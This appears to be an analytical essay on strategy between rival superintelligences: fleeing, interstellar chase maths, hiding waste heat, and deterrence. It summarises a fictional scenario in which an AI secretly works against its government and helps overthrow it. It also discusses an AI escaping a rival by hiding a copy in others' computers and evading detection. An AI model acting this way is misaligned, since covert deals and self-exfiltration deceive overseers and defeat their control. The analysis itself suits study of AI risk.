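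The condition for retreat applies to superintelligences as well as animals. Evolution shapes animal strategies over many contests, while two superintelligences may meet only once, but the condition only compares what the weaker side can expect from each choice. An agent that plans can improve its options beforehand, for example by building ships and finding a refuge. Unlike an animal, it can also ask what the rival would offer it to stay.

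Planning agents might also settle on the reverse arrangement, in which the weaker fights and the stronger retreats. Maynard Smith and Parker found that this can be stable if an injury is severe enough, though they thought it unlikely in nature. If the stronger wins 98 per cent of fights, the harm it suffers from an injury must be more than 49 times the value of the prize.

### When to leave

Prey that wait too long to flee get caught, but running from every distant predator leaves less time for feeding and mating. In 1986 the biologists Ydenberg and Dill proposed that prey should flee once they stand to lose as much by staying as by fleeing. *FEAR, Spontaneity, and Artifact in Economic Escape Theory* (Cooper, Samia and Blumstein, 2015) reports that hundreds of studies support the predictions of this model and its successors. Animals let a predator come closer if fleeing would mean abandoning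 food, and they flee sooner if the predator approaches quickly or if they are far from a refuge. In most of the studies, the "predator" was a person walking towards the animal.

Many animals leave well before they have to. Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush*, used records of observers walking towards birds of 178 species in the United States and Australia. Birds of 79 per cent of the species tended to flee soon after noticing the observer. One explanation is that a bird cannot feed properly while it watches a predator, so it loses less by leaving. A threatened civilisation has a similar problem, because it has to maintain sensors, patrols and dispersed industry for as long as it stays.

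Waiting to see the predator approach is much more dangerous over interstellar distances. In the opening case, the first AI would see its neighbour's launch only 4.4 years before the ships arrived. The weaker party therefore has to decide based on what it knows about the neighbour's abilities and aims, perhaps long before the neighbour decides anything. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about rival states, similarly concludes that a state whose opponent is about to gain a permanent lead in AI cannot usefully strike first. It can only try to cut itself off from outside interference before the opponent acts, and even that might fail.

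If B leaves early, it may give up a deal that would have been better for both sides. Suppose B can flee now, for an expected 5, or negotiate in the hope of getting 5.5. While they talk, A moves its warships closer, and B's chance of escaping falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Flight would then be worth only 1, so if the talks failed B would fall back on war, which is worth 1.2. B should therefore wait only if it thinks the talks have at least an 88 per cent chance of success.

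That estimate probably overstates the value of waiting, since A no longer needs to offer 5.5 once B cannot leave. B should insist that any agreement take effect while it can still leave. It could also send a small party ahead and continue the talks from home. If B's ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the party would be eight light years away by the time B received a reply to a greeting sent forty light years. But if A discovered the party, it might conclude that B had never intended to stay.

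### Why the stronger may attack a fugitive

An agent that flees may return as a rival. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario about competition between American and Chinese AI systems, in which American defence officials fear that a rogue AI would help their country's adversaries. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with rival cities and returned with a mostly native army that destroyed the city.

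In the example, A already expects to lose 6 if B tries to escape, because B may take the cluster. Suppose A also thinks that B, if it escapes, has a 5 per cent chance of returning and doing damage worth 60. With a 0.6 chance of escape, that adds 0.6 × 5 per cent × 60 = 1.8 to A's expected loss. A would now concede up to 7.8 to keep B from leaving, but it also has a stronger reason to attack first. A may therefore offer B better terms or kill it, depending on whether A can still reach it.

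Preparations for flight may also look like preparations for war, because a launcher that can send a colony ship to another star can also send a projectile to A's home. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram of ship would strike with as much energy as about 100,000 tonnes of TNT. A fleet heading away from A is less alarming, although it could later change course toward A.

A and B could avoid an attack if A granted B part of the distant cluster. If A gave B a region worth 5.5 and carried B there in A's faster ships, B would get a little more than it could expect from fleeing, without the risk of dying on the way. A would keep the rest of the cluster and know where B was. B would still have to trust A during the journey, when A could easily destroy it.

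A might also limit how many stars B could settle or which weapons it could build. But distance makes such limits hard to enforce. Suppose B's new home is 100 light years away and B starts to break the agreement. A would not see this for 100 years, and its ships would need another 111 years to arrive. If B had enough material to double its industry every ten years, that industry would be about two million times larger by then.

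A could reduce the delay by stationing inspectors in the region and giving them enough force to stop B on their own. B would then live beside an armed garrison, which might make new demands once B had given up its chance to leave. Each side would need to believe that the inspectors would enforce the agreement and nothing else.

### The bargain in *AI 2027*

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, two superintelligences solve this problem by building the enforcer together. The stronger is Safer-4, an American AI that follows its developers' aims. The weaker is DeepCent-2, a Chinese AI that secretly doesn't care about China and wants to keep gathering power, computers and certain kinds of information forever. In July 2028 it contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge and asks what Safer-4 will offer.

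Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets a minority of them. That includes a few extra per cent for agreeing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The scenario does not give the exact split. Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes describe the way it was reached as closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to a traditional negotiation.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to enforce their treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither side gains by backing out halfway. China's leaders believe they are carrying out an ordinary peace treaty, but Safer-4 has told the White House about the real one. Once most of the computers in both countries run Consensus-1, an attacker would first have to win a civil war at home, so the AIs do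 not need to find every old chip.

The weaker AI, DeepCent-2, does much better in this outcome than the 2 per cent in the example might suggest, but it is not very far behind its rival. Five months before the deal, the American AI of the time speeds up research 200-fold and its Chinese rival 150-fold. China also has an army and its own robot factories, so a war would be dangerous for both sides. DeepCent-2's share seems to depend on that danger, since the scenario never suggests it could escape into space alone.

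DeepCent-2 also gives up China, which it does not want but which matters to Safer-4, in return for resources that matter to both. A weaker party that plans to leave could make a similar trade by offering its home system undamaged in exchange for safe passage.

The scenario is fiction, and its authors say this ending makes optimistic assumptions about controlling AI. Even if such a bargain is possible between near-equals on one planet, it would be much harder across a large technology gap. B might be unable to check a Consensus-1 design that A had helped create. If they were forty light years apart, news of each side's progress in replacing chips would also take forty years to reach the other.

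### Goals that make flight worthless

The value of flight, R, depends on what the weaker party wants. An agent that needs only one star for its research may lose almost nothing by moving. One that wants as many stars as possible may do well if it can reach an empty region and grow there. Flight is worth less to either agent if it is impatient. At a tenth of the speed of light, a journey of forty light years takes 400 years. An agent that values each year 1 per cent less than the one before would discount the stars it reached by more than 98 per cent.

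Fleeing does little for an agent whose goal is tied to one place. An AI built to protect a planet's inhabitants cannot achieve its goal by leaving them behind, and it may be unable to take billions of people with it. It might still send a few of them away as insurance, but most of what it values would remain within A's reach.

Moving away is equally useless to an agent that mainly wants to control what the stronger party does. If B wants to stop A from creating minds that suffer, for example, it gains nothing by settling a distant galaxy while A continues. It would do better to accept a very small share of the resources in return for A's promise to stop, provided B can verify that A keeps it. If A knows this, it can ignore any threat to leave, and it may be able to offer B less than it would offer a rival that wanted only resources.

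## Whether a fleeing party can be caught

The examples so far assumed a chance of escape. Better technology can reduce that chance only so much, because even the most advanced pursuer cannot send anything faster than light. If a fugitive already travels at nearly the speed of light, its pursuer can go only slightly faster.

### The chase

Suppose a fugitive travels at 0.99c, where c is the speed of light, and the pursuer sets out a year later at 0.999c. The fugitive is then 0.99 light years ahead, and the pursuer gains 0.009 light years on it each year. It catches up after 110 years, about 110 light years from home. In general, if the fugitive's speed is v, the pursuer's is w and the head start is T, the chase lasts

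t = vT/(w − v).

Light would need 99 years to close the same gap, so better engines could shorten the pursuer's chase by at most a tenth. A slow fugitive would be caught much sooner. If it fled at 0.1c with a one-year head start, a pursuer travelling at 0.9c would catch it six and a half weeks after setting out.

In the opening case, the two AIs have those speeds but start 40 light years apart. If the first AI flees directly away from its neighbour, the neighbour sees it leave 40 years later. The neighbour's ships then need another 55 years to catch the first AI, 9.5 light years from its old home.

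The fugitive could use the delay to stop and build. If it stopped at a star 4.2 light years away, it would arrive 47 years before its pursuers. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors in 31 years. The fugitive might have the power of a whole star by the time its pursuers arrived, but it would have to fight them with worse weapons.

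### How expansion can end a chase

A faster pursuer always catches up eventually if space is not expanding. Between groups of galaxies, it may never catch up, because the expansion of space keeps increasing the distance left to cover.

To see why, imagine a map that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies stay at fixed points on it. If space expands at a constant rate H, distances grow by a factor a = e^(Ht) after time t. A ship that always moves at speed v past the galaxies around it covers less and less of the map each year. Even with unlimited time, the distance it covers on the map is only

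∫₀^∞ v e^(−Ht) dt = v/H.

Light that leaves after a head start T can cover at most (c/H)e^(−HT). It is always gaining on the fugitive, so it fails to catch up only if this limit is no greater than the fugitive's. That happens when

T ≥ ln(c/v)/H.

Ord calculates that c/H will settle at about 17.3 billion light years, so 1/H will be about 17.3 billion years. A fugitive travelling at 0.99c needs a head start of ln(c/v)/H, which is 0.01005 times 17.3 billion years, or about 174 million years.

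This assumes that the fugitive keeps its speed up. Expansion reduces the momentum of anything that coasts, in proportion to 1/a. Let γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) at launch, and let u = γv/c, which is proportional to the launch momentum. The ship's speed is then cu/√(a² + u²), and its total distance on the map is

(c/H) ∫₁^∞ u da/(a²√(a² + u²)) = (c/H)√((γ − 1)/(γ + 1)).

To stay ahead of a pursuer travelling at the speed of light, a fleeing party needs a head start of ln[(γ + 1)/(γ − 1)]/(2H), where γ is its Lorentz factor at departure and H is the Hubble rate. This follows from setting the distance the party can cover equal to the distance light can cover. At 0.99c, γ is 7.09 and the head start is about 2.5 billion years.

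| Fugitive's launch speed | Head start needed if it keeps its speed | Head start needed if it coasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 12 billion years | 23 billion years |
| 0.8c | 3.9 billion years | 12 billion years |
| 0.99c | 174 million years | 2.5 billion years |
| 0.999c | 17 million years | 770 million years |

The expansion rate is not yet constant, because matter still affects it. With Ord's present-day values, the figure becomes about 166 million years for a fugitive that stays at 0.99c and remains about 2.5 billion years for one that coasts. The calculation also ignores gravity, which stops the Local Group from expanding, and the time a ship would lose by stopping to refuel. It assumes that the pursuer knows which way the fugitive went and, most importantly, that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, a faster pursuer may always catch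 up eventually.

A fugitive that starts farther from its rival depends less on cosmic expansion to escape, because the rival must wait for light from the departure to arrive and then cover the original distance. In the same approximation, a fugitive that flees directly away at a constant v = 0.99c can never be caught if it starts at least (c − v)/(2H), or 87 million light years, from its rival.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that some groups could flee so fast that nobody would ever catch them. This would be very hard with a short head start. With a head start of one year, a ship could stay ahead of light forever only by keeping its speed within six parts in a hundred billion of the speed of light. Each kilogram of the ship would then carry as much energy as is released by converting 93 tonnes of matter entirely into energy. A slower ship could still escape if its rival took too long to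 work out where it had gone, which is the case Armstrong and Sandberg have in mind.

### What a fugitive can still reach

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for something leaving Earth now to affect them. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics (2025)* notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away. About three more galaxies pass out of reach each year, or one in every five billion of those still within reach.

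Any urgency for a fugitive therefore comes from its rival, because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach slowly. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion would lose about 20 per cent. Better engines could easily make up for a short delay, because a ship that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light (c) can reach f³ times the volume that light can. Going from 0.5c to 0.8c would roughly quadruple the number of reachable galaxies.

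Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry their 30-gram replicator and a braking rocket. A swarm of collectors around the Sun would power the launcher.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
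| 0.8c | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because the probes coast and because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. With a 500-tonne replicator, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years.

A civilisation with a Dyson swarm would need only a tiny fraction of its energy to flee. The swarm would produce enough energy to launch one fusion probe in 14 millionths of a second. The same launch would take nearly five years of humanity's energy use, at the 12 trillion watts Ord gives, so escape would be much harder for a party still confined to a planet.

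Dust could change these figures greatly. Armstrong and Sandberg expect only about one in 31 probes travelling at 0.99c to avoid a fatal grain over the greatest distance they can reach, so they assume 40 are sent to each galaxy. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, each of the most distant galaxies would require more than 700 trillion probes by the same reasoning.

Ord calculates that nothing leaving today can travel more than about 8.2 billion light years and still return, so a stronger party that fears only a fugitive's return could safely ignore one that settles farther away than that.

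### Escaping is harder than outrunning

A fugitive loses its head start if the pursuer sees it preparing to leave. The launch may be easier to hide. If Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher sent 500 fusion probes in a day and wasted half its energy, it would give off heat at about one seventy-millionth of the rate at which the Sun gives off light. An observer many light years away might miss that, but one in the same solar system would probably detect it.

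Yurtsever and Wilkinson calculate that an observer near a fast ship's path would see the microwave radiation scattered by the ship brighten quickly as the radiation's apparent temperature fell. They know of no natural source that would produce the same pattern. The signal is much weaker at 0.64c than at 0.95c, and it is strongest ahead of the ship. Seen from directly behind a ship moving at 0.9c, the reflected radiation would have one-nineteenth of its original frequency and be very hard to find.

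Braking is also easier to see from the destination than from home. At 0.8c, a glow that is equally bright in all directions, as measured on board, looks 81 times brighter from straight ahead and 81 times fainter from directly behind than it would if the ship were still. A fleeing party might therefore stop without its neighbour noticing from home, but the neighbour could easily detect the braking with any sensors it had already placed at the destination.

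Even at much lower speeds, gas and dust between stars damage a ship. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) studied Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send gram-scale craft to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. It found that dust could wear away about half a millimetre of a craft's surface over roughly that distance. Gas could damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre, but would damage graphite much less. If the wear grew in proportion to distance, a journey thirty times as long would remove about 1.5 centimetres, and a larger probe could carry a shield that thick.

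These hazards affect the pursuer too, and more severely if it has to travel faster. Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the safe speed inside a galaxy at about 0.64c, because above that speed collisions between atomic nuclei begin to create new particles. If neither side can build a good enough shield, this limit would narrow the gap between their speeds.

The fugitive can also add hazards. If it drops gravel while travelling at 0.99c, a pursuer at 0.999c would hit the gravel at 0.82c, and each gram would release as much energy as about 16,000 tonnes of TNT. The pursuer could avoid the gravel by flying a slightly different path, but only if it suspected the gravel was there.

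A laser reaches a slow fugitive quickly. If a ship has been travelling at 0.1c for a year when its rival fires, the beam arrives 41 days later. By then, the information the rival used to aim is 74 days old. In that time, a sideways velocity change of one kilometre per second could have moved the ship only about 6 million kilometres off course.

If the ship is travelling at 0.99c, the same beam takes 99 years to reach it. In that time, changing its sideways speed by one kilometre per second could move the ship 3 billion kilometres off its original path, slightly more than the distance from the Sun to Uranus. The ship's motion away from the laser also makes the beam about 200 times less intense when it hits. Better engines therefore protect a fugitive from lasers as well as from pursuing ships.

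A fugitive can gain resources only by stopping, and its pursuer may reach its destination first. Suppose the neighbour in the opening case responds to the first AI's departure by sending probes to every star in the region, so it does not have to know where the first AI is going. The first AI can arrive before the probes only at stars within about eight or nine light years of its home. If stars are as common there as near the Sun, it has about ten to choose from. If the neighbour sent its probes before the first AI left, there may be no star the first AI can reach before them.

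Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a dominant group could send "police probes" throughout most of the reachable universe to prevent escapes. The probes could stay inactive in each galaxy until someone arrived. Because launching them takes so little energy, they seem a much greater danger to a fugitive than ships chasing it.

### Scattering

The weaker party can improve its chances by sending many ships in different directions. If it sends 500 and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the pursuer would need a 99.998 per cent chance of destroying each ship.

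A fleeing party may need only one survivor, because it mainly has to save information. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could store 5 × 10²² bits, about twenty times all human data when they wrote. A replicator carrying that much data could rebuild a civilisation without bringing its old machinery.

However, the ships' chances of escaping are rarely independent, because the ships may share an engine design, a launch site or a software flaw. In each row of the table, every ship has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, but the chance that at least one escapes varies greatly between rows.

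| What determines the ships' chances | Chance that at least one of 500 escapes |
|---|---|
| Each ship's fate is independent | 99.3 per cent |
| A 90 per cent chance that the pursuer can find every ship; otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance | 10 per cent |
| A 99 per cent chance that the pursuer can find every ship; otherwise all escape | 1 per cent |

In the last two cases, sending another thousand ships would make almost no difference. The weaker party would do better to vary the ships' designs, materials, speeds and departure dates. It should also make sure that no ship carries information about where the others are going, so that the pursuer cannot find them all by capturing one.

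A large technology gap makes shared weaknesses more likely and harder to correct. The weaker party can vary only the features it knows about. If all its ships produce a trace that its scientists have never discovered, the pursuer may be able to use that trace to find every ship, however much their builders varied the designs.

### Hiding

In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg said that a sufficiently advanced and well-organised civilisation could hide very well. But any civilisation that uses energy continuously has to get rid of it as heat, even if its machines become more efficient. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) points out that computers now use far less energy per calculation than they did in the 1960s, but they use much more in total and still turn all of it into heat.

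A fugitive could try to make its heat harder to see by radiating it at a lower temperature. To emit power P at temperature T, a sphere must have a radius R such that

P = 4πR²σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴),

where σ is a physical constant and T₀ is the temperature of the microwave background, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). The table shows the sphere needed to radiate the Sun's whole output, and its mass if each square metre weighed one gram.

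| Temperature | Radius of sphere | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun | 1 per cent of the Moon |
| 30 K | 170 times that distance | 1.4 Earths |
| 3 K | Half a light year | An eighth of the Sun |

Hiding this way therefore takes enormous amounts of material and may be a poor use of it. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) found that the most productive design for a given mass was generally a small, hot sphere, which would be easier to detect.

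The fugitive could instead turn some of the starlight into a narrow beam and point it away from its rival. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), the share of the energy that must still leave as heat is at least the temperature of the radiator divided by that of the star, or about 5 per cent for a 300 K radiator around the Sun. But the fugitive cannot use the beamed energy for computing or industry, and almost all the energy it does use will end up as heat.

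Staying small is much more effective. A settlement that used 12 trillion watts beside a Sun-like star would emit one 30-trillionth as much power as the star. If its energy use doubled every year, it would take about 38 years to reach 1 per cent of the star's output. During that time it could build a great deal without standing out, at least to a distant observer with modest telescopes.

In a large galaxy, even a civilisation that captured the light of billions of stars could escape human notice. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, compared the light of 129 nearby galaxies with models of their stars, dust and black holes. They found no sign of waste heat from technology. In tests with artificial signals, they could detect swarms that captured about 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies where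 few new stars were forming. In a galaxy of 250 billion average stars, that would be the light of at least ten billion of them.

A stronger party would have far better telescopes, so a fugitive should hide where natural infrared light masks its waste heat. Curtis and colleagues recommend searching the outskirts of quiet galaxies, where this light is weakest. A fugitive would be safer among dust or near an active black hole. A good observer might still find it, because dust that gives off heat also reddens the light passing through it, while waste heat can appear without this reddening.

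Radiating at a very low temperature does not always hide a fleeing party either. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by B. C. Lacki for galaxies enclosed so completely that they radiated at just above the temperature of the microwave background. It covered about three million galaxies and found none. If humans can rule out such galaxies, a superintelligence could too. The search does not rule out a few cold machines in an otherwise normal galaxy.

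A fugitive could postpone its visible work. Ord suggests that an expanding civilisation could stay dark in each galaxy until light leaving that galaxy could no longer reach any other civilisation in time to warn it. A fugitive could likewise wait until its light could no longer reach its rival. If it wants to compute as much as possible, the delay might help, because erasing information takes less energy as the universe cools. Ord calculates that in 150 billion years the same energy could support about 6,000 times as much computation, though other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting to compute. But while the fugitive waits, someone else may take the galaxy.

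### Escape at each distance

When both parties are on the same planet, a technology gap nearly decides whether the weaker one can escape. The stronger party can watch every launch site, and a laser can hit a rising rocket almost immediately. The weaker party may have a better chance if it hides a copy of itself in an ordinary memory chip or in someone else's computers. A copy that is not running gives off no waste heat, but it cannot do anything until someone or something starts it.

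A technology gap matters almost as much within one solar system as between stars. A ship moving at 0.1c needs 55 hours to travel forty times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, while a beam moving at the speed of light needs five and a half. The fugitive must therefore avoid notice for days, or hide something small and cold among the outer comets and wait for a better opportunity. A stronger party that already has sensors throughout the system could probably prevent both.

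Within a galaxy, the effect of the technology gap depends on how fast the weaker party can travel. A fugitive travelling at speed v needs a head start of at least L/v − L/w to cross a distance L before a pursuer travelling at speed w. Across the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way, this is about 890,000 years if the fugitive travels at 0.1c and the pursuer at 0.9c, but only about 910 years if they travel at 0.99c and 0.999c. Space inside the galaxy does not expand, so the fugitive never gets permanently out of reach. It still has to hide or defend itself after it arrives, and its rival's better sensors and weapons matter then.

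The same is true of a flight to Andromeda, which is also in the Local Group. Only a fugitive that leaves the group can get away permanently, and then its speed and how early it leaves matter far more than any improvement its pursuer can make. The stronger party would best use its advantage by sending probes to other galaxy groups first, because they could then be waiting even for a fugitive that had outrun every ship behind it.

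## How a weak party can deter a strong one

A weaker party may have no way to escape, because its rival's probes are already waiting wherever it could go, and it may be sure to lose a war. It can still be safe if attacking it would cost the stronger party more than conquest is worth. A stronger party that cares only about resources should hold back if

qD > G,

where

- q is the chance that it suffers retaliation
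- D is what it would then lose
- G is what it would gain by attacking.

The weaker party can deter an attack even if it would lose the war and not survive. Suppose the neighbour in the opening case owns 300 stars and would gain one more by conquering the first AI. If the neighbour would permanently lose five stars to retaliation, it should not attack when the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent.

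France built its nuclear forces on this reasoning. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, credits the strategist Pierre Gallois with the idea that the weak can deter the strong, which justified a small but independent force. France could not match the Russian or American arsenals, which now exceed 5,000 warheads each. It aimed instead to be able to do unacceptable damage to any attacker (Vigilant, 2026, *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence*).

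However, France is weak mainly in size. Vigilant says that France cannot overwhelm the best defences with numbers, so it relies on excellent technology to get a modest number of weapons through. France is therefore evidence that a poor party can deter a stronger rival when it is about as advanced. A party with much worse technology might not get a single weapon through.

### Why an attacker cannot be sure of escaping punishment

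Janne Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applied Cold War reasoning to a civilisation that is considering destroying another that might become a threat. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Korhonen assumes that technology eventually reaches practical limits and that no attack or defence works every time.

The attacker has to find everything that could strike back, and its information is old. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. The attacker would see the victim as it was about 200 years earlier, and the attack would take at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilisations, the total delay would be almost 900 years. In that time the victim could build weapons or send out colonists.

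The attacker may also misjudge how advanced its target is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might also imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into revealing themselves. A party that really is weak therefore gets some protection, because an attacker may suspect it is bait. The protection is much smaller if the attacker is a neighbour that has watched the weak party grow from nothing for centuries, since that history would be harder to fake.

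Even a few survivors might eventually retaliate. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years, not the little more than 700 that Korhonen gives. Even 1,400 years is a short time for an attacker that wants lasting safety. Machines could recover much faster. A one-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would match the mass of Mercury in 68 years, if it had enough material and nobody found it. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but the war would then take more resources.

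Other civilisations might see the attack and decide that the attacker threatens them too. Korhonen thinks the likeliest witnesses are colonies or relatives of one of the two parties. Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that a witness may be more capable than the victim and may value the victim's survival, which would give it a reason to act against the attacker without being attacked itself.

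Dam counts a warning as a weapon if it brings someone else's strike. It may be the best weapon available to a party with poor technology, because its neighbour could not build anything that would catch a radio signal already sent. But the warning works only if someone capable of striking is listening and wants to help. A witness a thousand light years away could not strike the attacker until about two thousand years after the broadcast, because neither the signal nor the strike can travel faster than light.

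Korhonen argues that if civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to prepare, and if they are close together, many of them will notice the attack. Neither protection would help much if the two parties were forty light years apart in an otherwise empty galaxy, but the attacker could not be certain that the galaxy was empty.

### Korhonen's formula

In Korhonen's model, the attacker goes unpunished only if it identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate and faces no other civilisation that is able and willing to punish it. The chance of punishment is

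P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness acts).

The table shows the result when the attacker is equally certain of all four conditions. The last column assumes that the conditions always fail together, for example because one undetected flaw in the attacker's plan would make all four fail.

| Certainty about each condition | Chance of punishment if independent | Chance of punishment if all fail together |
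|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 34 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 18.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 99.75 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

If the conditions are independent, an attacker that wants to reduce the chance of punishment to 1 per cent must therefore be about 99.75 per cent certain of each. They are probably not independent, because an attacker with an accurate map of the victim's system is more likely both to identify the right targets and to hit them. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have, but an attacker that estimated them separately could get a misleading answer.

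A technology gap can also make the attacker more certain of several conditions at once. Suppose better telescopes and weapons raise its certainty about each of the three conditions that concern the victim from 95 to 99.9 per cent, while its certainty that no witness will act stays at 95 per cent. The chance of punishment falls from 18.5 to 5.3 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from witnesses. A party that is far enough behind may therefore depend on others for its safety.

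### What retaliation can take away

Korhonen used human nuclear strategy to set a threshold for deterrence, an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything the attacker has. One study assumed that the United States and Russia could deter each other if each could destroy any ten of the other's cities. The ten largest American cities held about 24.5 million people, or 7.9 per cent of the population. Others have suggested that much less damage would be enough. If a single probe could ruin an attacker's home planet and nearly everything it valued was there, an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment would be well above Korhonen's threshold.

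The neighbour with 300 stars has much less to fear. If it would lose one star to retaliation, an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment amounts to an expected loss of 0.185 of a star, or 0.06 per cent of what it owns. Since it would gain a whole star, it would have to stand to lose at least 5.4 stars to be deterred. Korhonen's threshold reflects what human governments find unbearable, but a superintelligence might willingly lose 10 per cent of its resources to gain 20 per cent.

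Destroying the energy collectors around a star leaves the star intact, so the attacker can rebuild them. If retaliation wrecked the collectors around five of the attacker's stars, and each set took 31 years to rebuild, as Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest, the attacker would lose about 155 years of one star's output. That is far less than the billions of years of output it could get from the star it conquered.

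Survivors who might attack again are a more serious threat to a neighbour that has not yet dispersed its industry, because they could force it to disperse permanently. If dispersal reduced the neighbour's output by a tenth, it would lose the equivalent of thirty stars. It would then be better off not attacking to gain one extra star if the chance of leaving such survivors was more than about 3.3 per cent.

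### Weapons that survive the first attack

A second strike is retaliation by forces that survive a first attack. France has relied on submarines for its second strike since 1972, but it also keeps nuclear-armed aircraft, partly so that a technological surprise cannot defeat its whole deterrent. A technologically weaker superintelligence has even more reason to vary its forces, because its rival may already know of such a surprise. Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), recommends a powerful second-strike capability even between equals, but expects a second strike to do less damage than the first attack because the attacker has had so long to prepare for it.

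The first AI's most powerful weapon would also be the easiest to destroy. If it has surrounded its star with collectors, an emitter 60 kilometres wide could focus a laser on an Earth-sized planet forty light years away. A beam carrying the whole output of a Sun-like star could destroy the planet, and the neighbour would get no warning, even with better technology. But the collectors are large, warm and easy to find, so the neighbour would aim its own lasers at them first, also without warning.

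Small, cold ships hidden far from the star are more likely to survive. By Korhonen's figures, 60 tonnes of ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would strike with about as much energy as all the nuclear weapons on Earth. This would be catastrophic for an unprepared planet, but at that speed the neighbour would have centuries to aim its lasers at the ships.

Suppose the first AI hides 10,000 weapons. If the neighbour finds and destroys 90 per cent of them in its first attack and intercepts 99 per cent of the rest, ten get through. If better technology raises these figures to 99 and 99.9 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.1. The first AI would then need a million weapons to expect ten hits, a hundred times as many as before, because the tenfold improvements at the two stages multiply.

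Interstellar distances remove one danger of nuclear deterrence, the pressure to launch within minutes of a warning. The weaker party's weapons will take decades or centuries to arrive anyway, so it can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened.

The victim of an attack may not know who attacked it. *Colder Wars* points out that investigators on Earth can track a missile to its launch site or trace a bomb from the composition of its fallout. An asteroid from the victim's own outer system would carry no such evidence. An attacker could even use an object stolen from another civilisation's system, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party.

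If the first AI knows of only one neighbour, it might decide to retaliate against that neighbour for any attack, whoever seems responsible. The neighbour would then be in danger whenever anyone else attacked the first AI. This gives the neighbour a reason to protect the first AI, but also a reason to disarm it before someone else attacks.

The survivors might also prefer not to retaliate, because revenge would not bring back what they had lost and could reveal where they were hiding. One solution in *Colder Wars* is a fleet that waits in deep space, listens for a regular signal from home and attacks if the signal stops. The attacker cannot persuade such a fleet to hold back, but the fleet could attack by mistake if the signal stopped by accident. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a thousand years is 9.5 per cent. The neighbour would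 face this risk even if it never intended to attack.

### Too weak to threaten or strong enough to retaliate

Korhonen also argues, without relying on exact probabilities, that attacking a weaker party for the sake of security looks like a mistake. If the weaker party can never harm the stronger, destroying it would not make the stronger safer, and the stronger would lose a possible trading partner. If the weaker party can do harm, it may retaliate against an attack.

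The argument fails for a party that is harmless now but will be dangerous later, because an attacker may be able to destroy it before it can retaliate. Korhonen accepts that humanity may be in this position. He compares a hostile civilisation watching the Earth with the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet nuclear test. He thinks a civilisation that relied on radio signals to detect humans would have to attack this century, using forces already within about a hundred light years. After that, humans would probably be well established in space and building their first interstellar craft.

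A party can also be dangerous without having a second strike. Suppose the first AI has launchers that could hit its neighbour, but they are all in one place and the neighbour could destroy them in a single attack. The neighbour would have a security reason to attack and little retaliation to fear. This may be worse for the first AI than having no weapons at all, so a weaker party should hide its first weapons, or make them hard to destroy, before it builds many more.

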